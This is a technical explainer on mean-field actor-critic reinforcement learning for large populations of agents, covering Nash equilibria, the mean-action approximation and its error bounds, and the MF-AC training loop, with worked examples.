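# Mean-field actor-critic learning in large populations, and why its equilibria can be socially poor

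## Learning among many agents: the background

Mean-field actor-critic learning is a way of training very large numbers of interacting agents, such as simulated drivers, traders or robots. Each agent observes its situation, acts and receives its own reward, which also depends on what the others do. A few agents can each learn to respond to every other one individually, but this becomes impractical with hundreds, so each agent instead responds to a summary of the crowd, such as the average action of its neighbours or the distribution of the whole population over places and actions. The training procedure comes from reinforcement learning, the analysis of how selfish agents end up behaving comes from game theory, and the idea of replacing a crowd with an average comes from statistical physics.

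Training in such systems can reach an equilibrium, a point at which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Whether it does is a separate question from whether the equilibrium is good, because every agent could still be better off if they all changed their behaviour together.

### One agent, learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (a position on a map, say), takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, and that the rule giving these probabilities stays fixed over time. The second assumption fails when other agents are learning too.

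A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

Most of the machinery works with two functions. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$ from there on. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. $V$ is therefore just the average of $Q$ over the policy's own choice of action. $Q$ also obeys a recursion, since the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next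 step:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates state and action values with a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. For an agent that always heads right, the value of the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.98$. The value of the left-hand cell is about 0.86. In the middle cell, stepping left and then heading right has an action value of about 0.79, compared with 0.98 for stepping right.

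### The actor and the critic

That calculation used the rules of the corridor. A reinforcement learner normally does not know the rules and has only the states, actions and rewards that it has met. One family of methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, estimates $Q$ from experience and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Another adjusts the policy directly. Suppose the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ is its expected return. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

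$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^\pi(s,a) \,\big].$$

The first factor is the change in parameters that would make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The second scales that change, making it large for actions with high long-run reward and small for actions with low long-run reward.

The catch is that nobody hands the agent $Q^\pi$. The simplest substitute, an algorithm called REINFORCE, is the discounted reward that actually followed the action, which is right on average but very noisy, since a good action can precede a run of bad luck. Actor-critic methods learn the estimate instead. The policy network is the actor. A second network with parameters $\phi$, the critic, estimates $Q$, and training it means shrinking the gap between the two sides of the recursion above:

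$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a) - y\big)^2\big], \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\phi^-}(s',a').$$

Here $\phi^-$ is an older copy of the critic's parameters. Without it, the target would shift with every update to the critic. Many methods also store past transitions in a replay buffer and sample from it during training, so that each transition can be used several times.

Subtracting a baseline from the action values refines the update further. Suppose the agent in the corridor still picks its direction at random in every cell (a left step from the left-hand cell leaves it where it is). In the middle cell, stepping right is then worth about 0.93 and stepping left about 0.55, both less than before because the agent keeps wandering afterwards. Both values are positive, so the update makes whichever step the agent takes more likely, and the policy comes to favor right only because the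 updates for right are larger. Subtracting the average of the two values, 0.74, gives $+0.19$ for right and $-0.19$ for left, so the update now makes a left step less likely when the agent takes one. The usual baseline is $V^\pi(s)$, and the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without biasing it. Action probabilities always sum to one, so the gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ average to zero under the policy, and they still average to zero when all are multiplied by the same number.

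### Several agents and the Nash equilibrium

The standard model for $N$ agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. All agents share a state and act simultaneously at each step. Agent $j$ receives a reward $r^j(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$ that can depend on everyone's action, and the current state and joint action determine the probabilities for the next state. The value of a state to agent $j$ depends on every agent's policy, so agent $j$'s best policy is defined only once the other agents' policies are fixed.

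The usual answer is the Nash equilibrium. Write $\pi^{-j}$ for the policies of everyone except $j$. A set of policies $\pi_*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, in every state and for every agent $j$,

$$v^j(s;\, \pi_*^j, \pi_*^{-j}) \;\ge\; v^j(s;\, \pi^j, \pi_*^{-j}) \quad \text{for every alternative policy } \pi^j.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent is already doing the best it can given what the others do. A stochastic game always has at least one Nash equilibrium in which the policies do not change over time. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) builds its method on this result, which dates from 1964.

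A game can have several Nash equilibria. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, describe two cars at an intersection that can each yield or rush. It is an equilibrium for the first car to rush and the second to yield, and so is the reverse. The definition gives no way to choose between them. An equilibrium can also be worse for every agent than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and self-interested learners that converge to it get 1 each. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, but they cannot reach it by acting separately.

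### Why learning separately is unstable

The cheapest way to train many agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of the scenery. What agent $i$ then experiences as the rule of its environment is an average over the others' behaviour:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}).$$

The environment's transition function $P$ stays fixed, but $\pi^{-i}$ changes every time another agent updates its policy, so the transition function $P_i$ that agent $i$ faces changes too. Garrido-Merchán notes that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process exactly when the other agents' policies are fixed, which they are not during training. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, point out that this causes a practical problem for the replay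 buffer, because its older transitions were generated while the other agents followed policies they have since changed.

How much this matters in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. Yang and Wang cite a proof that policy gradient learning can fail to converge even in simple games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Yet Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that a single-agent algorithm with one policy shared by all agents had repeatedly matched the state of the art on cooperative benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly had ten agents or fewer, and cooperative tasks with one shared policy are about the easiest case, so the results are weak evidence about learning among a thousand self-interested drivers.

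Noise also increases with the number of agents. An agent's reward depends on what everyone did, so it varies in ways that a learner looking only at its own action can't explain. Lowe and colleagues consider $N$ agents, each starting out equally likely to choose either of two actions, who are rewarded only if they all choose alike. They conclude that the probability of a one-sample gradient pointing in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$. The argument is cleanest if the reward requires one particular action from everybody. If either unanimous choice is rewarded, their contributions cancel and the true gradient at the starting point is zero. With ten agents who must all choose the same named action, about one sample in a thousand carries any signal. Baselines would normally help, but a baseline is an estimate of future reward, and it keeps going out of date as the other agents learn.

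### The joint-action explosion

The obvious fix is to give the critic every agent's action. Once the critic conditions on the full joint action, the environment is stationary again, because the next state depends on the actions and not on the policies that produced them. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of $N$ agents has $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^N$ joint actions. With 5 actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions, ten have about 9.8 million, and 100 have $5^{100}$, or roughly $8 \times 10^{69}$. At a trillion joint actions per second, trying each of these once in a single state would take more than $10^{50}$ years.

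This count overstates the memory problem, because a neural network does not store a table and could take the same joint action as 500 numbers, five per agent. But the network still has to learn a function over all the joint actions from the tiny fraction that training visits. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, caution that exploring joint actions and learning coordinated behaviour can still require substantial data and computation as $N$ grows. Separately, Yang and Wang note that computing an equilibrium is intractable in the worst case even for two players.

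### Shared information in training, local information in use

A second difficulty with joint actions is that a driver on the road does not know what every other driver is doing at that moment. Separating the actor from the critic helps, because the critic is needed only during training, which usually happens in a simulator where all the information is available. The critic can therefore use all of it, while the actor, which has to work on its own after training, uses only what its agent will be able to observe. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

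Lowe and colleagues turned it into a training method. Agent $i$ has an actor $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ that depends on its own observation $o_i$ alone, and a critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that depends on information $x$ about the whole state and on every agent's action. The actor's update is the policy gradient from before with the larger critic plugged in:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) \,\big].$$

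That form applies to policies that give each action a probability. Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), uses deterministic policies, in which the actor outputs a single continuous action. The update shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents' rewards can differ or conflict. Computing the critic's training target also requires the other agents' current policies. Lowe and colleagues do not consider this very restrictive in simulation, and they offer a version in which each agent learns approximate models of the others. Yang and Wang consider it a strong assumption for many real applications.

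MADDPG has fallen out of use. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods often perform better, though the centralised critic has spread widely. The critic's input includes the joint action, so it still grows with every agent, and Cui and colleagues identify the centralised critic as the reason such methods are hard to extend to large populations. Mean-field methods keep the critic but reduce the size of its input.

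### Where the mean field comes from

Physicists faced the same combinatorial explosion much earlier. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each pointing up or down and tending to line up with its neighbours. A 5-by-5 grid has $2^{25}$ configurations, about 34 million. The mean-field approximation, which dates back to work on magnetism in 1907, has each spin respond to the average of the spins around it. This reduces a problem about many interacting bodies to a problem about one body and a field.

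Game theory took up the idea in the 2000s, when Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) and Lasry and Lions (2007) introduced mean-field games, which have infinitely many identical and anonymous players. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a crowd walking towards a destination, where dense areas slow everyone down. Walkers are affected by how many people are in the way, not by who they are, so the theory models only a representative player and the distribution of the population. Economists had studied games with a continuum of players since the 1960s, but the newer theory avoids representing the continuum explicitly. Unlike particles in physics, players plan. Each walker's best route depends on the distribution of the crowd, which in turn results from everyone taking their best route.

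Yang and Wang retell a standard example in which a meeting starts when 90 per cent of the participants have arrived. Each participant dislikes being late and dislikes waiting, and therefore wants to know the true starting time $T$, which depends on when the others come. To find $T$, one guesses its value, works out everyone's best arrival time given that guess, takes the time at which 90 per cent would then be present as the new guess, and repeats until $T$ stops changing. The single number $T$ summarises the crowd's behaviour, and in a large enough crowd no one person's arrival changes it. The method assumes that the participants are interchangeable and that each affects the others only through $T$, and neither assumption holds if the meeting cannot start without the chair.

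### Two literatures that share the name

"Mean field" now refers to two rather different things in research on learning agents, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

In the line of work that Yang and colleagues began in 2018, the population remains finite. Each agent still has its own critic, but the critic takes the agent's own action and the mean action, which is the average of the neighbours' actions, instead of the full list of actions. A mean-field actor-critic algorithm in this sense is an ordinary multi-agent one with a much smaller critic. The approximation ignores which neighbour did what. With 5 actions, the mean action consists of the five fractions of neighbours taking each action. If an agent has 99 neighbours, the number of possible crowd descriptions drops from $5^{99}$ to about 4.4 million, and the critic can apply what it learns about one average to similar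 ones.

In work based on mean-field games, the population is infinite and the mean field is a probability distribution over states, actions or both. Researchers solve this infinite problem, in which no single agent influences the population, and use the solution as an approximation for a large finite population. They also use actor-critic methods here, to find the representative agent's policy without a known model. The infinite-population limit also applies to mean-field control, a cooperative problem in which a planner looks for the best policy for all agents to share. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction between the empirical average of a finite population and the distribution of an infinite one.

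Averaging over neighbours loses information in the critic, and the loss depends on how differently the neighbours behave and how much those differences matter. The infinite-population limit is exact only for infinitely many agents, so it introduces error when the policy is applied to a finite population. Cui and colleagues prefer the limit for theory because the convergence proof for neighbour averaging needs very strong assumptions. But neighbour averaging better describes a problem with a few hundred agents on a grid, each interacting with its dozen nearest neighbours.

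## Replacing the crowd by its average

Neighbour averaging shortens the critic's input by replacing every action except agent $j$'s own with the mean action. Yang and colleagues justify this with an assumption about how neighbours affect agent $j$ and then a Taylor expansion, with most of the risk of error coming from the assumption.

### Splitting the critic into pairs

The assumption is that agent $j$'s action value is an average of terms that each involve one neighbour:

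$$Q^j(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g(s, a^j, a^k).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, the sum runs over $j$'s $n$ neighbours, and the pair function $g$ gives the value of $j$'s action alongside one neighbour's action. The designer chooses the neighbours. Agents outside the neighbourhood do not appear in the formula, but Yang and colleagues note that they still matter indirectly because neighbours have neighbours of their own. Every term uses the same function and weight, so neighbours must be interchangeable. Each term contains only one neighbour, so the joint effect of two neighbours is always the sum of their separate effects.

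This assumption is stronger than it looks because it applies to the action value, which includes all future rewards, and not just to the immediate reward. Those future rewards depend on how the neighbours react to one another, so the action value may not split into pairwise terms even when the immediate reward does.

In exchange, the critic becomes much smaller. With 5 actions, the pair function has 25 values in each state, one for each combination of an agent's own action and a neighbour's action, however many neighbours there are.

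### The expansion

Yang and colleagues write each action as a vector with one entry per available action, containing a 1 for the action taken and 0 elsewhere. The average of the neighbours' vectors is the mean action, a list of fractions. Each neighbour's action is then the mean plus a deviation:

$$a^k = \bar a^j + \delta^k, \qquad \bar a^j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k a^k, \qquad \sum_k \delta^k = 0.$$

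The deviations sum to zero because that is what subtracting an average does.

Now suppose that the pair function is defined for every vector of fractions, and not only for vectors with a single 1, and that it is twice differentiable there. Taylor's theorem expands it around the mean action:

$$g(s,a^j,a^k) = g(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \nabla g(s,a^j,\bar a^j)\cdot\delta^k + \tfrac12\, R^k, \qquad R^k = \delta^k \cdot \nabla^2 g(s,a^j,\tilde a^k)\, \delta^k.$$

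The gradient and the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2 g$ are both taken with respect to the neighbour's action. The equation is exact for some point $\tilde a^k$ on the line segment between the mean action and $a^k$.

The next step is to average over the neighbours. The first term is the same for all of them. In the second term, the gradient is also the same for all of them, because it is taken at the mean action, so it comes out of the sum and multiplies $\sum_k \delta^k$, which is zero. This leaves

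$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) = g(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_k R^k \;\approx\; g(s,a^j,\bar a^j).$$

Dropping the remainders gives the mean-field critic, whose input has the same size for ten neighbours as for a thousand.

Yang and colleagues bound the remainders by assuming that the pair function is $M$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance between two points. The eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix then lie between $-M$ and $M$, so $|R^k|$ is at most $M$ times the squared length of $\delta^k$. That squared length is at most 2, so each remainder lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, and the total error is at most $M$.

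A little algebra tightens this. The average squared length of the deviations is exactly $1 - \sum_i (\bar a^j_i)^2$, where $i$ runs over the actions, so the error is at most

$$\frac{M}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_i (\bar a^j_i)^2\Big).$$

This is zero when all the neighbours do the same thing and largest when every action is equally common. Neither bound shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. Yang and colleagues therefore add an informal argument that, among similar and nearby agents, the remainders act like small random fluctuations and tend to cancel. They can cancel only if the pair function curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, because if it curves upwards everywhere, every remainder is positive.

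### Five neighbours and two actions

Suppose an agent choosing whether to go up or down has five neighbours, three going up and two going down. Going up is worth 4 when paired with a neighbour who goes up and 1 when paired with one who goes down. Under the pairwise assumption, going up is worth $(3\times4 + 2\times1)/5 = 2.8$.

The mean action is $(0.6, 0.4)$. The three neighbours going up deviate from it by $(0.4, -0.4)$ and the two going down by $(-0.6, 0.6)$, so the deviations sum to zero. The pair function also needs values between "up" and "down", which the game does not define. One choice is $1 + 3u^2$, where $u$ is the "up" entry, since it gives the required 4 at $u=1$ and 1 at $u=0$. At the mean action it gives $1 + 3\times0.36 = 2.08$, which is 0.72 too low.

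The expansion accounts for this gap. The slope at $u = 0.6$ is 3.6, so the first-order terms are $3\times3.6\times0.4 = 4.32$ and $2\times3.6\times(-0.6) = -4.32$, which cancel. The second derivative is 6, so each neighbour going up has a remainder of $6\times0.16 = 0.96$ and each one going down has $6\times0.36 = 2.16$. Their average is 1.44, and half of that is 0.72. With $M = 6$, the original bound allows an error of 6, which is too large to be useful because it is twice the difference between the best and worst pair values. The tighter bound allows 1.44.

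But $1 + 3u$ also gives 4 and 1 at the two ends, and at $u = 0.6$ it gives exactly 2.8. The same method works for any finite set of actions. If a pair term is worth $q_i$ whenever the neighbour takes action $i$, its average over neighbours is $\sum_i \bar a^j_i q_i$, which depends on the neighbours only through the fractions. The remainder came from the choice of curve, and a critic network that takes the fractions as input can learn the straight line instead. So with discrete actions the Taylor step need not add any error, and the only approximation is the pairwise assumption. With continuous actions, however, the average can be an action that no neighbour takes. If one neighbour steers 30 degrees left and another 30 degrees right, the average is straight ahead.

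A critic that takes the mean action can also represent values that are not sums of pair terms, as long as they depend only on the fractions of agents choosing each action. In one of Yang and colleagues' test problems, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and all agents share a reward that rises to a peak and then falls as the total increases. No sum of pair terms produces that shape, but the fractions over the whole population determine the total exactly. Another test problem is the Ising model, where a spin's reward depends on its neighbours only through their sum. Both are good tests of whether many agents can learn at once, but averaging loses nothing in either, so they give little evidence of how much it loses in other problems.

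### Equal averages, different situations

Averaging can reduce an agent's reward when it matters which neighbour acted. Suppose a driver has five cars nearby, one directly ahead and four behind, and exactly one of the five brakes. The mean action is one fifth braking and four fifths continuing, whichever car brakes. Continuing is worth $-10$ if the car ahead brakes and $+1$ if one of the others does, while braking is always worth 0. If each car is equally likely to be the one braking, a critic given this mean action can at best learn the average value of continuing, $(-10 + 4)/5 = -1.2$. The driver then brakes every time and earns 0. A driver who knew which car was braking would continue in four cases out of five and earn 0.8 on average.

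The average also loses information about combinations of actions. Suppose four neighbours stand at a heavy table, two at each end, and the table moves only if somebody lifts at each end. When two of the four lift, the mean action is half lifting and half not, whether they are at opposite ends (worth 1, say) or at the same end (worth 0). Giving each neighbour its own weight in the pairwise sum would solve the driver's problem but not this one. Any sum of separate contributions gives the two same-end pairs the same combined total as two opposite-end pairs made up of the same four people, whereas the true totals are 0 and 2.

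### Types and weights

The first major fix was to keep several averages instead of one. Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, sort the neighbours into types with similar goals and behaviour, and give the critic one mean action per type. Each term in their factorisation contains one representative of every type, so actions of different types can interact. If the types in the table example are "left end" and "right end", the critic can tell the two arrangements apart, because two lifters at opposite ends give lifting fractions of 0.5 and 0.5, while two at the left end give 1 and 0.

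The Taylor argument still works when deviations are measured from each type's own mean. Subramanian and colleagues bound the error by $L\varepsilon/2$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant and $\varepsilon$ bounds the average deviation (strictly, the proof needs a bound on the deviation's squared length). They also show that their bound on the average deviation falls when two types get separate means. If five allies all attack and five enemies all retreat, every agent is about 0.71 away from the common mean but exactly at the mean of its own type. If the allies retreat and the enemies attack instead, the common mean stays the same, while the two type means swap.

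Subramanian and colleagues gave one algorithm for types known in advance and another that infers them from observations, and both beat single-type methods in simulated many-agent games. Using more types requires a larger critic. Two types double the size of its crowd input, and if every agent has its own type, that input becomes the full joint action again.

Other methods keep a single average but give some neighbours more weight than others. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) selects the neighbours that matter most to an agent and averages only those. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights each neighbour's action by its estimated causal effect on the agent. Either could help the driver if training puts nearly all the weight on the car ahead.

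Weights add computation, though. Carmona and Laurière count about $N^2$ operations per time step to evaluate every pair in a population of $N$ agents, but only about $N$ if agents interact through a fixed number of averages. For 1,000 agents, that is about a million operations compared with a thousand. These counts cover only simulating the population, and finding a good policy takes more computation. In *Bi-level Mean Field*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticize weighted methods for bringing back the pairwise computation.

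Zheng and colleagues compromise by weighting groups of agents instead of individual agents. A network compresses each agent's state, observation and action into a short code, and a clustering algorithm regroups the agents by code at regular intervals. The critic gets a plain average of the agent's own group and a weighted average of the other groups' means. Zheng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several tasks. Their error bound does not explain the improvement, because it has the same form as the one Yang and colleagues proved for plain averaging.

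### Choosing what to summarise

The mean action is only one possible summary of the crowd, and the right one depends on how the crowd affects an agent. *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shou and Di, 2020) trains drivers who choose which zone of a city to enter next in search of passengers. It keeps the term "mean action" but defines it as the ratio of ride requests to drivers in the zone the driver enters. In its two-driver example, a driver who alone enters a zone with one \$7 request faces a ratio of 1 and an action value of 7. If the other driver enters too, the ratio is 0.5 and the value is 3.5, since each has an even chance of getting the passenger.

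The rule for allocating passengers justifies using the ratio of requests to drivers in the zone the driver picks. Requests go at random to the drivers in that zone, so the ratio gives the chance of a fare directly (any ratio above 1 means a certain fare). The fractions of drivers entering each zone would not give that chance without the number of requests. The Taylor argument does not justify the ratio, which is not an average of actions, counts the driver's own move, and changes with the zone the driver picks. Shou and Di also argue that the critic does not need to know where the other drivers started, since their actions already determine where they end up. The ratio omits the state of every other zone, which matters once the driver has to move on.

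The critic can instead take the population's whole distribution over states and actions, usually as a histogram. If the agents are anonymous, this loses no relevant information about the population, but the input can be very large.

Most of these options have a common form. Let $\nu(x,a)$ be the share of the population in state $x$ taking action $a$, and let $f(x,a)$ be a list of numbers that describes one agent. The summary is the population average of that list:

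$$m = \sum_{x,a} \nu(x,a)\, f(x,a).$$

Choosing a summary mostly means choosing $f$. For example, $m$ is the mean action if $f$ records only which action the agent took, and the full distribution if $f$ has a separate entry for every state-action pair.

### Learning the summary

In *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) assume that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through a short summary of this form, with an unknown $f$ that they learn from data.

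Their test is a one-step routing game with five origins, five destinations and two layers of four intermediate nodes. An agent's state is its origin and destination, and its action is to pick one node in each layer. That makes 25 states and 16 actions, so the full distribution has 400 entries. But the network has only 56 links, each route uses three of them, and delay on a link depends on the share of the population using it. Apart from a small fixed penalty for each route, only the 56 link loads matter.

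Averaging a simple description of each agent does not recover those loads. The description has 26 entries: five for the origin, five for the destination and 16 for the pair of nodes chosen. Suppose half the agents travel from origin 1 through node 1, the other half travel from origin 2 through node 2, and the rest of the route is the same for everybody. If the two halves swap nodes, the link loads change but the average description stays the same, because it doesn't record which origin went with which node. The average therefore determines the loads on the 16 middle links but not on the 40 outer links.

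Makkar and colleagues fix this by passing each sampled agent's description through a neural network before averaging. The network can then compute a number that is 1 for agents who travel from origin 1 through node 1 and 0 for all others, and the average of that number is the load on the link. A network applied after averaging, however large, can't recover the load.

They trained six models to predict an agent's reward from its own state and action plus some information about the population:

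| Model | Information about the population |
|---|---|
| Single-agent | none |
| Raw mean | average of the 26-entry descriptions, then a network |
| Learned mean field | each description through a network, then the average |
| Finite-sample oracle | true link loads, estimated from the sampled agents |
| Infinite-population oracle | exact link loads |
| Full distribution | 400-entry histogram of the sampled agents |

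The data consisted of up to 200,000 logged observations, each with a snapshot of up to 1,024 sampled agents. After training, Makkar and colleagues solved the game that each model implied and measured the resulting policy's exploitability under the true rewards. Exploitability is how much one agent could gain by deviating while all the others keep to the policy.

With the most data, the two oracles had the lowest prediction error and exploitability and were nearly tied. The learned summary came next on both measures, followed by the raw mean and the single-agent model. When the snapshot contained only one agent, the learned summary lost its advantage over the raw mean, as expected, because there was nothing to average.

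On average, the model given the full distribution did worse than the one given the learned summary, although the full distribution contains everything the summary could contain. The two models had almost the same number of parameters, 37,297 for the full distribution and 37,209 for the learned summary, but matching them required passing the 400-entry input through layers only 20 units wide, against 64 in the other network. The full-distribution model also had to learn from a noisy histogram and work out which entries share a link. Makkar and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture or a larger training budget could change the result. The comparison is therefore evidence that a short summary helps when data and network size are limited, not that more information does harm.

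They also prove a bound on exploitability for a multi-step version of the method, provided that the true model is among a finite set of candidates and the logged data are good enough to evaluate one near-equilibrium policy and one good reply to it. One error term shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of logged episodes and another as the inverse square root of the snapshot size, so collecting more episodes can't make up for small snapshots. The algorithm in the proof requires too much computation to run, and the experiment tests only the step that learns the summary.

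The one-step game also avoids a difficulty that no choice of $f$ removes. Makkar and colleagues prove that a summary can fail to determine the action value even if it contains everything relevant to the current reward and transition. In their example, agents first move to one of two places, and the crowd has no effect on that step. At the next step, the reward in the first place equals the share of the population there. Moving to the first place has value 1 if everybody else is going there and 0 if nobody is, but the summary is the same in both cases when the agent decides. A critic that takes only the current summary is therefore accurate for only one population policy at a time, and that policy keeps changing during training.

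## The training algorithm, step by step

The critic is accurate only for the crowd's current policies, so it has to change as they change. Training therefore alternates small updates to the critic with small updates to the actor. Yang and colleagues call their version MF-AC. They also developed MF-Q, a mean-field form of Q-learning without an actor.

### One round of training

In MF-AC, every agent $j$ has an actor with parameters $\theta^j$ and a critic with parameters $\phi^j$. It also has a slowly changing copy of each, called a target network, with parameters $\theta^j_-$ and $\phi^j_-$. One round has seven steps:

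1. Each agent feeds the current state $s$ to its actor and draws an action from the resulting probabilities.
2. The simulator averages the actions of each agent's neighbours, which gives agent $j$ its mean action $\bar a^j$.
3. All agents act at once. Each receives its own reward $r^j$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$.
4. The algorithm stores the state, actions, rewards, mean actions and new state in a replay buffer.
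5. For each agent, it draws $K$ stored transitions at random and fits the critic to a target computed from them.
6. It moves the actor's parameters along the policy gradient, using the critic's estimates.
7. It moves each target network a small step towards the network that it copies.

The target in step 5 is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$y^j = r^j + \gamma \sum_{a} \pi_{\theta^j_-}(a \mid s')\; \mathbb{E}_{\bar a'}\big[Q_{\phi^j_-}(s', a, \bar a')\big], \qquad L(\phi^j) = \frac1K \sum \big(y^j - Q_{\phi^j}(s, a^j, \bar a^j)\big)^2.$$

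The sum averages over the agent's own next action, and the expectation averages over its neighbours' next actions. The buffer does not contain the next mean action $\bar a'$, but the algorithm could obtain it by sampling the neighbours' next actions from their current policies. The pseudocode for MF-Q instead reuses the mean action from the present step, which takes less computation but is accurate only if the neighbours behave much the same from one step to the next. The pseudocode for MF-AC does not specify which method to use.

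The actor's gradient in step 6 is the usual policy gradient with the smaller critic plugged in:

$$\nabla_{\theta^j} J \approx \frac1K \sum \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi_{\theta^j}(a \mid s)\; Q_{\phi^j}(s, a, \bar a^j), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\theta^j}(\cdot \mid s).$$

The agent in the earlier example has three neighbours going up and two going down. Going up was worth 4 alongside a neighbour going up and 1 alongside one going down. If the values for going down mirror these, an accurate critic estimates the value of going up at 2.8 and going down at 2.2. An agent that picks either with equal probability earns 2.5 on average, so the advantages are $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, and the update makes going up more likely. If three neighbours were going down and two up, the same update would make going down more likely.

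In step 7, each target parameter moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards its current counterpart: $\phi_- \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\phi_-$. Yang and colleagues set $\tau = 0.01$ in one of their experiments. At that rate, a target network takes about 69 updates to close half the gap to a network that has stopped changing.

### What runs after training

Only the critic takes the mean action as an input, so MF-AC fits the pattern of centralised training with decentralised execution. After training, each agent can act without anyone computing the mean action of its neighbours. The crowd's behaviour during training still affects the actor, because the critic's estimates, which depend on the mean action, determine which actions become more likely. But a trained actor can respond to a change in the crowd's behaviour only if the change shows up in its observation.

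MF-Q works differently because its policy is computed from the critic's estimates, so an agent needs a mean action whenever it acts. This is circular, since each agent's choice depends on its neighbours' choices at the same moment. Yang and colleagues avoid this by having agents respond to the mean action from the previous step, which means each agent has to know what its neighbours just did.

### Separate networks or shared ones

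Yang and colleagues describe MF-AC as on-policy, meaning that it learns from actions chosen by its current policy, although their pseudocode draws old transitions from a buffer. Their code for the battle game, a simulated fight between two armies, appears to have been on-policy. *Pytorch Version for Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a third-party rewrite of that code on GitHub, uses the learning rate and loss weights that Yang and colleagues list for the game, and it discards its data after every update. Shou and Di, who train drivers to choose zones, use a replay buffer and train one actor and one critic for all drivers.

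| | Yang and colleagues, pseudocode | GitHub rewrite of the battle code | Shou and Di |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | an actor and a critic per agent | one model per army | one actor and one critic for all |
| Training data | random draws from a buffer | latest episodes only | random draws from a buffer |
| Critic estimates | value of state, action and mean action | value of observation and mean action | value of observation, action and mean action |
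| Critic's target | reward plus average next value under the policy | discounted rewards to the end of the episode | reward plus highest next value |
| Exploration | sampling from the actor | sampling, plus a bonus for randomness | a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ |
| Target networks | small step each round | none | full copy at intervals |

Shou and Di use epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability $\varepsilon$, which shrinks during training, a driver picks a random move; otherwise, it follows the target copy of the actor. After each simulated episode, the algorithm draws one batch from the buffer and updates each network once.

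The critic's target also differs. A critic that uses the highest next value, as Q-learning does, estimates the return of a driver who will choose perfectly from the next step on. That is higher than the actor's return while it is still learning. The mismatch disappears if training ends at an equilibrium, where every move a driver makes with positive probability is equally good, so the average over those moves equals the maximum.

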